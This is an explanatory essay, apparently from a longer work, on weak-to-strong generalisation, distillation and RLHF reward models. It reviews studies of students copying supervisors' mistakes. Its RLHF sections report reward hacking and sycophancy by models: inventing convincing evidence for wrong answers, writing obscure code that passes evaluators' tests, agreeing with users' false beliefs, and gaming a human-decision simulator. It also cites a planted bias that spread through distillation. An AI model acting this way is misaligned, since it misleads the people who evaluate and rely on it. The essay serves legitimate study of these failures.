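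They also prove a limit on how far the two can drift apart:

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C × √(disagreement between them),

where C is a constant and the errors and the disagreement are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit works in both directions, so disagreement makes room for improvement without guaranteeing any.

In theoretical work on simpler networks, the improvement depends on when training stops. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student first learns the task and only later learns the errors that come from its teacher's limited capacity. Stopping in between gives the best result. But the best time to stop differs between tasks, and a task with several parts may have no single stopping point that suits them all. This student also can't recover anything its teacher was unable to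 represent, because it has no pretraining to draw on.

Training still needs to stop early when labels are plentiful. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a student with abundant data can outperform its teacher early in training, and finds that further training can settle on a solution that generalises poorly even though good ones exist.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that strong models in three series also overfitted to their supervisors' wrong answers in mathematics. Simply removing the wrong answers could lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the strong model weak on hard ones.

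### More labels

Extra labels teach a student about its supervisor as well as about the task. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, separate this effect from the effects of early stopping and differences in capacity. Their teacher and student are linear regressions of the same size, and the student trains until it fits its labels perfectly. The student beats its teacher only when the number of labels falls within a certain range, because too few labels teach it too little of the task and too many give it enough information to reproduce the teacher's errors.

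When the student had more features than its teacher, whichever was scarcer, labels or features, determined how much of the teacher's error the student avoided. Adding more of the other only made the student's estimates less noisy. So collecting more labels can help or hurt, depending on which is scarcer.

The same pattern appears in real language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student models of up to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on the outputs of teacher models, using up to 512 billion tokens. Some students beat weaker teachers, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that this advantage shrank towards zero as the amount of teacher-labelled data grew, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

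A weak teacher does less harm if the student has another source of information. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of real text and the predictions of a 0.7-billion-parameter model that had seen less data. With a weight of 0.2 on the teacher and 0.8 on the real text, the student was 1.3% more accurate on later tests than a model trained without a teacher, but 1.2% worse at predicting text like its training data. Training on a teacher's predictions alone, which is closest to learning from a judge, was generally worse than training on a mixture.

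### When the supervisor is out of its depth

In the main OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of questions it had trained on, but a person overseeing a very capable model may have to judge things unlike any they have judged correctly before.

One response is to collect labels only where the judge is reliable, as the vault's developers planned to do. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models did well on the test set as a whole, even when the training puzzles were very easy. But on hard puzzles, where a weak judge would most need help, they did no better than without fine-tuning.

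The alternative is to have the supervisor label unfamiliar questions anyway. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. A strong model then learned from those labels. On 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model was less accurate than its supervisor.

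Copying alone can't explain that, because a perfect copy would be as accurate as the supervisor. The supervisor may make the same confident mistake on many corrupted photographs, and the student may then exaggerate it, much as students in earlier experiments exaggerated their teachers' strongest tendencies. *Trust Functions* (2026) also describes confidently wrong labels as the main danger when the data changes, and cites work in which such labels destabilised the student's learning.

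Jeon and colleagues found that supervisors also become less consistent on unfamiliar data. They trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random starting weights, and accuracy varied much more on new kinds of data than on familiar ones. Their method, RAVEN, exploits this variation by training the student on a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels and adjusting each supervisor's share as the student learns. RAVEN first trains the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree, to keep it from favouring whichever supervisor it resembles at the start.

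The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it never saw a correct label. Across image classification, text classification and choosing between replies, RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33% to 57%. One supervisor in the text tests was trained on Indian medical exams and labeled questions from American ones.

RAVEN works when at least one supervisor is more accurate than the others and the examples they agree on are mostly labeled correctly. Hacked footage from the vault would fool every supervisor, so they would all agree on the wrong answer. RAVEN would then treat the theft as an easy example and train the student on it first.

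## Which of the supervisor's mistakes get copied

The supervisors in OpenAI's main experiments made whatever mistakes small language models happen to make. In further experiments, Burns and colleagues chose the mistakes themselves. They kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed only which labels were wrong, and this was enough to make students succeed or fail.

### Mistakes made to order

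In the simplest experiment, a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family read short science questions, and the researchers recorded its internal activity on each one as a long list of numbers, or *features*. The student was a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving all the other features a weight of zero.

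The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000. Their accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%, depending on how many features they used. Their students were little more accurate, and agreed with them substantially more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had learned the supervisors' mistakes too.

For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the error rate matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because random mistakes follow no pattern that a student could learn.

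The researchers also randomly flipped some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it averaged away the added noise but still copied the supervisor's own mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned large language models on labels with different patterns of mistakes. They put the wrong labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, those it was most confidently right about, or a random selection. The error rate always matched that of a real weak supervisor, but PGR varied widely.

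The pattern of the supervisor's mistakes also affected how quickly students learned them. With a real small model as supervisor, students often improved for a while before they began to learn its mistakes. They learned the mistakes much faster when these fell on the longest questions, and often kept improving throughout when the mistakes were random. This fits the earlier bit count, since "reverse the answer if the question is long" is a very short rule, while a small model's mistakes take far more bits to describe.

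### When the supervisor's answer is in the prompt

To make copying as easy as possible, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, described in a later section, it was still only 0.046.

These students knew as much about the questions as before, and their labels contained the same mistakes. The only change was that they could now predict every label. Once copying was easy, knowing the right answer did almost nothing to prevent it. So when students in the main experiments outperformed their supervisors, it was probably in large part because the supervisors' mistakes were hard to predict.

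This case is extreme because the student could read the supervisor's answer in the test questions too. A model that learns from people usually has to infer what they would say, but the better it gets at this, the closer it comes to having their answers in the prompt.

### Splitting the supervisor's error

Li and Cai divide a supervisor's error into a part the student can reproduce and a part it can't. This division explains the results with linear classifiers, and it is exact for a linear student that minimises squared error.

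Let f be the true answers and e the supervisor's error on each question, so the supervisor's answers are f + e. The student can produce only certain patterns of answers. For example, a student that predicts house prices from floor area and location can't give different prices to two houses that match on both. Training finds the pattern closest to the supervisor's answers. For a linear student, the possible patterns form a flat space, so finding the closest one is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a floor.

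Now split both the truth and the error into a part that lies along the floor and a part at right angles to it:

f = f₁ + f₂ and e = e₁ + e₂.

The student's answers are f₁ + e₁, because the perpendicular parts vanish. Its own error is therefore

(f₁ + e₁) − (f₁ + f₂) = e₁ − f₂.

Since e₁ and f₂ are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the average squared errors:

supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

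student's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖f₂‖².

The student inherits all of e₁ and none of e₂. The remaining term, ‖f₂‖², is the error it would make even with correct labels.

Suppose the supervisor overprices large houses and also overprices houses with red doors, but the student has no information about doors. The student will learn to overprice large houses. It can't learn the mistake about doors unless large houses are more likely to have red ones, in which case it picks up part of the mistake through the size of the house.

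This explains Li and Cai's earlier example, in which supervisors with an error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6. A student trained on correct labels would have an error of 2.

| Error the student can't reproduce | Error the student can reproduce | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The classifiers that used 10 to 1,000 features are an extreme version of the second row. The student could reproduce every answer they gave, so the best-fitting student was an exact copy. Random flips are close to the opposite extreme because, with enough questions, almost none of the flipping follows a pattern that a linear classifier can express.

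*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) finds a similar asymmetry in *ridge regression*, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. A teacher fits noise in its training data if its penalty is too weak, and underestimates real effects if its penalty is too strong. In the paper's model, a student with its own penalty can outperform a teacher whose penalty was too weak, because the student shrinks the noise. It can never outperform a teacher whose penalty was already at or above the best value, because it can only shrink the understated effects further.

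This result assumes that both models penalise all weights equally. A student whose penalty suits the task better, perhaps because of its pretraining, can outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher. Such a student adds information about the task that the labels lack.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

If the student discards the errors it can't reproduce, the amount it discards should show how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this under certain conditions. They define *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's after training, and show that

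student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The theorem covers numerical predictions measured by squared error, and it applies to any supervisor. It assumes that the student can represent the truth and that training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over all the questions that might come up. It also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is *convex*, meaning that an average of any two learnable functions is also learnable. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network.

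The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the supervisor, the student and the truth. The student is the point closest to the supervisor in a convex set that also contains the truth. The angle at the student's corner must be at least a right angle, because otherwise some point between the student and the truth would be in the set and closer to the supervisor. The squared length of the side opposite that corner is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the inequality. If the set is flat, the inequality becomes an equality. If the student in the table could represent the truth, its errors would be 1 and 4, with misfits of 4 and 1.

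Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on small artificial networks and on predicting properties of molecules such as solubility. In both, the student's gain was very close to its misfit. They also used the relation to choose among students taught by different weak models, picking the one with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. On one set of molecules, this picked the student with the lowest actual error. That error was 1.07, compared with the 0.90 given by the relation, because a real student can't represent the truth exactly and is trained on a limited number of examples.

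This result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. When the researchers swapped the two artificial networks, so that the better one labelled data for the worse one, misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same reversal happened without a swap when they gave both networks much less pretraining data, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Developers can treat a model's disagreement with its judge as improvement only if they already know that the model understands the subject better.

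Most language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification. Where the set of possible students isn't convex, it proves a similar result for mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

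### Choosing between supervisors

Developers often have several sources of labels, such as different models or groups of experts. Li and Cai extended the theory to a student that trains on a weighted average of several supervisors' answers. Choosing the weights that make this average most accurate is a natural approach, but it can give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would discard. In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction, but only 0.34 when they were patterned.

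The supervisors' answers alone don't determine the right weights either. In an example from Li and Cai, each question comes with three coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student has access to u and z but not v. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v, and the other answers −2u + z − v. The true answer is either u/2 + v on every question (truth A) or −u/2 − v on every question (truth B), and unlabelled data can't distinguish the two.

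| Average squared error | If truth A holds | If truth B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of the best mixture | 2 | 2 |

The best mixture puts five-eighths of the weight on supervisor 1 under truth A and only three-eighths under truth B.

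An equal mixture of the two supervisors does nearly as well as the best mixture, so not knowing which truth holds adds little error here. The supervisors make opposite mistakes about u, and averaging cancels them. But both also add z, which is unrelated to the true answer, so z remains in every mixture and accounts for half of the remaining error of 2. Comparing supervisors shows only how their errors differ, so their answers contain no sign of a mistake they all make.

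It may not take many correct labels to find good weights. The excess error from imperfect weights is roughly proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of correct labels, and doesn't depend on the size of the student. This is encouraging for ordinary tasks, where an expert can check a few hundred answers, but nobody can supply the labels for questions like the vault's. The theory also covers only linear students and squared error, and Li and Cai tested it only on artificial data.

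### Faults that translation models inherit

Large networks trained on real text don't divide errors so neatly, but they show some of the same selectiveness. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied how faults pass from large translation models to smaller ones. Each teacher trained on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages. It then produced its own translations of the source sentences, and the student trained only on these. They compared each student with a baseline model of the same size trained on the original pairs.

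A model can memorise a translation so strongly that it completes it before seeing the whole sentence. Given only the Polish for "The team of Trinidad and Tobago", for example, a model may produce "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the original translations that the models reproduced word for word, this fault was 57% more common in students than in baseline models, even though the students had seen far fewer of the originals. The baseline models had seen them all, while the students had seen only the 18% or so that their teachers happened to reproduce. Students also got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often than baseline models, though this varied widely between languages.

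Some errors came from the student, not the teacher. One teacher correctly translated a sentence that ended with a stray web address, and its student learned to add the address even when given the sentence without it.

The students mostly did not pick up other faults. Where the original translation was poor, the student's version tended to be better than both the teacher's and the baseline model's. Where the teacher had very low confidence in its translation, the student rarely reproduced it. Students therefore inherited much of what their teachers had firmly memorised but little of what the teachers produced with low confidence. This matches the earlier finding that distillation exaggerates strong patterns and suppresses weak ones.

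### Spurious cues and social bias

A *spurious cue* is a feature that usually goes with the right answer without being the reason for it. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. It then mislabels the exceptions, such as cows in a desert, and a student could learn these mistakes because they follow a simple rule.

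Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed strong students whose supervisors have this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In their mathematical model, the supervisor's features mix up animal and background, while the student's features partly separate them. If the exceptions make up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data it labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, and it may fail to outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels. Experiments with ten pairs of models on standard image collections supported this.

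The vault has this kind of mismatch, because its labellers have experience with clumsy thefts but the worry is about plans unlike any of those. If the result carries over, more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

In ordinary distillation, where the student is usually the smaller model, reliance on spurious cues can get worse. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined teachers trained to ignore such cues by one of eight methods. Their students often didn't inherit this ability, and in many cases relied on the cues more than their teachers did. The ability transferred best between models of similar size. This looks like another drawback of copying, since a student can learn a teacher's answers without the correction that made them trustworthy.

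In a more careful comparison, *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found that distillation didn't make classifiers of internet traffic rely more on an obvious shortcut. A teacher that relied on the shortcut did pass on slight overconfidence. The temperature of the soft labels affected how much the student picked up from its particular teacher, and at the temperature that gave the best accuracy, the student picked up nothing specific to that teacher.

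That study also shows how easily resemblance can be mistaken for copying. Every student's pattern of scores was closer to one teacher's than to another's, but so was the pattern of a model that had learned from neither.

There is less evidence on social bias. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressing a model, including by distillation, changed its social biases in ways that ordinary performance scores didn't show. A student can also show a bias more often than its teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a bias that researchers had planted appeared in 69.4% of a teacher's responses and 76.9% of its student's.

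### Supervisors that resemble their students

If students copy the mistakes that are easy for them to represent, a supervisor similar to its student should be a poor choice. Goel and colleagues tested a version of this prediction with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor was to each student with a refined version of the chance-adjusted agreement measure described earlier.

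Students gained most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is further ahead of it, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the researchers controlled for those differences. They caution that this doesn't prove that similarity causes smaller gains. Testing that would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

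The same data also allow a direct estimate of how many mistakes came from the supervisor's labels. On questions that the strong ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. The ceiling model, which is the same model trained on correct labels, avoided these mistakes, so training on the supervisor's labels probably caused most of them. These runs used a version of the confidence loss, so plain fine-tuning might have produced more copying.

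Copying also had benefits. The student was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. So where those two models disagreed, the student agreed with the supervisor more often when the supervisor was right than when it was wrong. The supervisor correctly answered some questions that correct labels alone didn't teach the student to answer.

| | Average accuracy |
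|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the student with correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The last row suggests that a student could exceed the usual strong ceiling by combining its own knowledge with the supervisor's.

Dissimilar supervisors may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 language models by accuracy and compared only pairs from different developers. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after adjusting for chance. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. If the trend has continued, a second AI model used as a judge is less independent than it appears, and mistakes that both models make will pass through training without causing a disagreement.

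### Learning the annotator

All of these supervisors were models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for human patterns in three collections of language questions. Paid annotators both wrote the questions and supplied the answers, and a few people wrote most of each collection.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, then a strong language model, with and without a code identifying the annotator who wrote each question. Including the code improved accuracy on all three collections, though on one of them the improvement could have been due to chance.

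| Collection | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code | Largest average fall on new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% | About 10 points |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82.9% | 84.5% | About 5 points |

BERT could often tell which annotator wrote a question without being given the annotator's code. On CommonsenseQA, it identified the five most prolific annotators with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1, where missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. On MNLI, whose questions came from 380 people, it scored below 0.5.

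Recognising annotators is harmful only if models rely on it. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT on some annotators' questions and tested it on other people's, accuracy fell on every group of new annotators they tried for OpenBookQA, and on about half the groups for CommonsenseQA and MNLI. To check whether the new annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's questions from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which wouldn't happen if the questions were just harder. On MNLI it barely changed.

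A small model from 2019 could therefore learn particular people's habits from a few thousand examples, and part of its apparent skill at the task was familiarity with those people. However, these were writing habits, such as wording that happened to go with a correct answer. The experiment doesn't measure whether a model learns when a labeller will be *wrong*, but it makes that more plausible, since a model that can tell from a question's wording who wrote it has much of the information it would need.

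### What human mistakes are like

Human labellers make some random mistakes because they click the wrong button, lose concentration or guess. A student model can average these mistakes away, and a developer can remove many of them before training by having several people label each example.

Taking the majority answer from several labellers removes most random mistakes but makes mistakes that most of them share more frequent. If five labellers each err independently on 10% of questions, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1%. But if 70% of engineers hold the earlier misconception about dividing negative numbers, a majority of five is wrong on 84% of affected snippets, compared with 70% for a single engineer. Standard quality control therefore removes mistakes that students would have ignored, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones they can copy.

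There is good evidence that many human mistakes follow patterns. Goel and colleagues cite studies in which people, like AI judges, sometimes favoured longer answers or answers in a certain position. A preference for length is about as simple as the pattern students learned fastest, in which the labels on the longest questions were flipped. Goel and colleagues also cite a natural experiment in which recruiters preferred candidates whose knowledge resembled their own. Liu and colleagues point to medical labels biased towards certain groups of patients or certain imaging machines. All of these biases depend on things a capable model could detect.

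Human mistakes may also be getting easier for models to represent. Goel and colleagues mention an early trend in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text that expresses what people believe, including common misconceptions.

The best counterargument, made earlier, is that a student can learn where its judges are unreliable and still give the true answer, as long as the judges are usually right. Much human error on long or technical questions probably comes from judges who are unreliable but usually right. A student usually adopts a wrong answer only if it can recognise a type of question that most of its judges get wrong in the same way, and there are far fewer such questions than questions people find hard.

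Even so, this class matters most for a model that knows more than its judges. When several people label each example, the mistakes that remain are mostly shared, and shared mistakes tend to have a common cause that a model could learn. So although individual slips may look random, a model could probably copy most of the errors left in a carefully built dataset. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing human mistakes with an equal number of random ones, as Burns and colleagues did with small models' mistakes. The vault example doesn't require such a test, because the labellers there follow a simple mistaken rule of saying the diamond is there whenever it appears in the footage.

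## When the judge scores answers instead of writing them

In the experiments so far, the judge mostly supplied the answers and the student learned to reproduce them. Companies also train chatbots by having the model write answers and a judge score them. While a model that learns from the judge's answers is exposed only to the mistakes the judge happened to make, a model that learns from scores can try many answers and find ones the judge would wrongly accept, including some the judge would never have thought of.

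### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps. First, people choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, they train a second model to write answers that score highly. The reward model does the scoring in this step because asking people to score every attempt would cost too much.

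The usual formula for predicting a choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Reward models also train on cross-entropy, so the loss is lowest when the predictions match how often judges choose each answer. If a single set of scores can reproduce all of those rates, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B).

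A reward model is therefore a judge simulator that developers build on purpose, distilled from labels that record only which answer won.

Suppose a user asks what −7 // 2 gives in Python. One answer is "−3, because −7 divided by 2 is −3.5 and integer division drops the fraction", which is clear but wrong. The other correctly explains why Python rounds down to −4, but it rambles. If 80 of 100 engineers prefer the wrong answer, its score will be higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

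Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the third step, in which training maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard training pushes for high scores. If the model knows Python fairly well and starts out giving the right answer 70% of the time, training makes it worse:

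| Training pressure (β) | Chance of the wrong answer if it starts at 30% | Chance if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 4% |
| 2 | 87% | 14% |
| 3 | 96% | 39% |

A student trained on the engineers' choices as labels would minimize its loss by giving the wrong answer 80% of the time. Training on scores can push that rate well above 80%, because it rewards the model for giving the more popular answer rather than for matching how often the engineers chose it. A model that starts out nearly certain of the truth is safer, but high enough training pressure will still move it toward the wrong answer.

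Developers can get the same effect without the third step by drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With ten draws from the model that starts out giving the wrong answer 30% of the time, they would keep the wrong answer 97% of the time.

Real answers vary in more ways than these two. For prompts that contain a false belief, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with it exactly when e^(β × score) is higher on average among the answers that agree than among those that correct the user. Under strong pressure (large β), a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can be enough to increase agreement. Under weak pressure (small β), the result depends on the ordinary average of the scores. If judges favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1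 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Training would then push slightly towards correcting the user, even though the judges usually preferred agreement.

### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For each question, the first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

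The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple checks that evaluators had written in a pilot study.

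| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and was less likely to contradict itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program that evaluators accepted passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The version the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the error.

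The reading results are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passages, and that the model answering the questions received only the beginning of each one. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that part. The model therefore had almost no way to earn a higher score except by sounding convincing.

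Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The original team told them that limited information was part of a realistic setup.

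I think the experiment still shows what a model learns from scores when neither it nor its judge can see the facts. It doesn't show a model setting aside something it knew, as happens in the vault, because this model mostly had no way to know. The programming result may be more reliable, but training also cut off about a third of the problems there, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

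### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user when the facts don't support the user's view. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. Some raters may find agreement more supportive, while others may share the user's misconception. If raters share the misconception, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

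Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models pick up this preference. They took prompts in which a user states a false belief and, for each prompt, collected 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

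The problem has also reached users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

But human raters don't simply like being agreed with. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences.

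| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model distilled from one group's ratings would therefore pass on a bias that the other group doesn't have.

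AI judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony still included an instruction to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. They trained a small model with each guide, and another with a guide that favoured the opposite value. The models trained with the original guides ended up agreeing inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite guides. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and a random set of values produced differences in both directions.

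They also tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. It averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. This wide range suggests developers can largely train sycophancy out, at least on messages like these.

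The behaviour can also begin before a model's answers are scored. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's.

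Later training made the models more likely to give way in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their correct answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often. In one family of models, this tendency was worst after fine-tuning on example conversations, and the preference training that followed reduced it. In another family, it grew at every stage.

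### A simulator of human decisions

Reward models usually predict which answer people will like. In October 2026, Shu, Guo and colleagues described a reward model that predicts what people will conclude, in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Their participants read short social media posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written them. Each post came with a list of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict.

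The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people. With hints from leading language models, people were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a simulator, made of five small networks that read the internal activity of the language model Qwen 3.6, to predict how likely people were to answer "AI" for a given post and set of hints. Finally, they trained Qwen to write hints that earned a high value of

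reward = ln(predicted probability that a person decides correctly).

New participants who saw these hints answered correctly about 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for those who saw no hints and 55% for those given hints from the best alternative method. A similar test on guessing a politician's party from a speech showed a gain of about 10 points over a prompting method.

Shu and colleagues also used the new experiment to test the simulator. They compared its predictions with 11,774 of the later decisions, covering hints from four differently trained models.

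| What the model's training rewarded | Predicted accuracy of people | Actual accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted by the simulator | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by an AI posing as a person | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Hints that people prefer | 51.4% | 54.3% |

With each group split by who had really written the post, the simulator's predictions of how often people would answer "human" were off by 4.5 points on average. That is good for a simulator that had never seen hints from these models. But it clearly overestimated the rate for the model trained to raise the simulator's predictions. Training had produced some hints that worked on people and others that worked only on the simulator. Anyone who checked progress by the simulator's score alone would have overestimated the gain.

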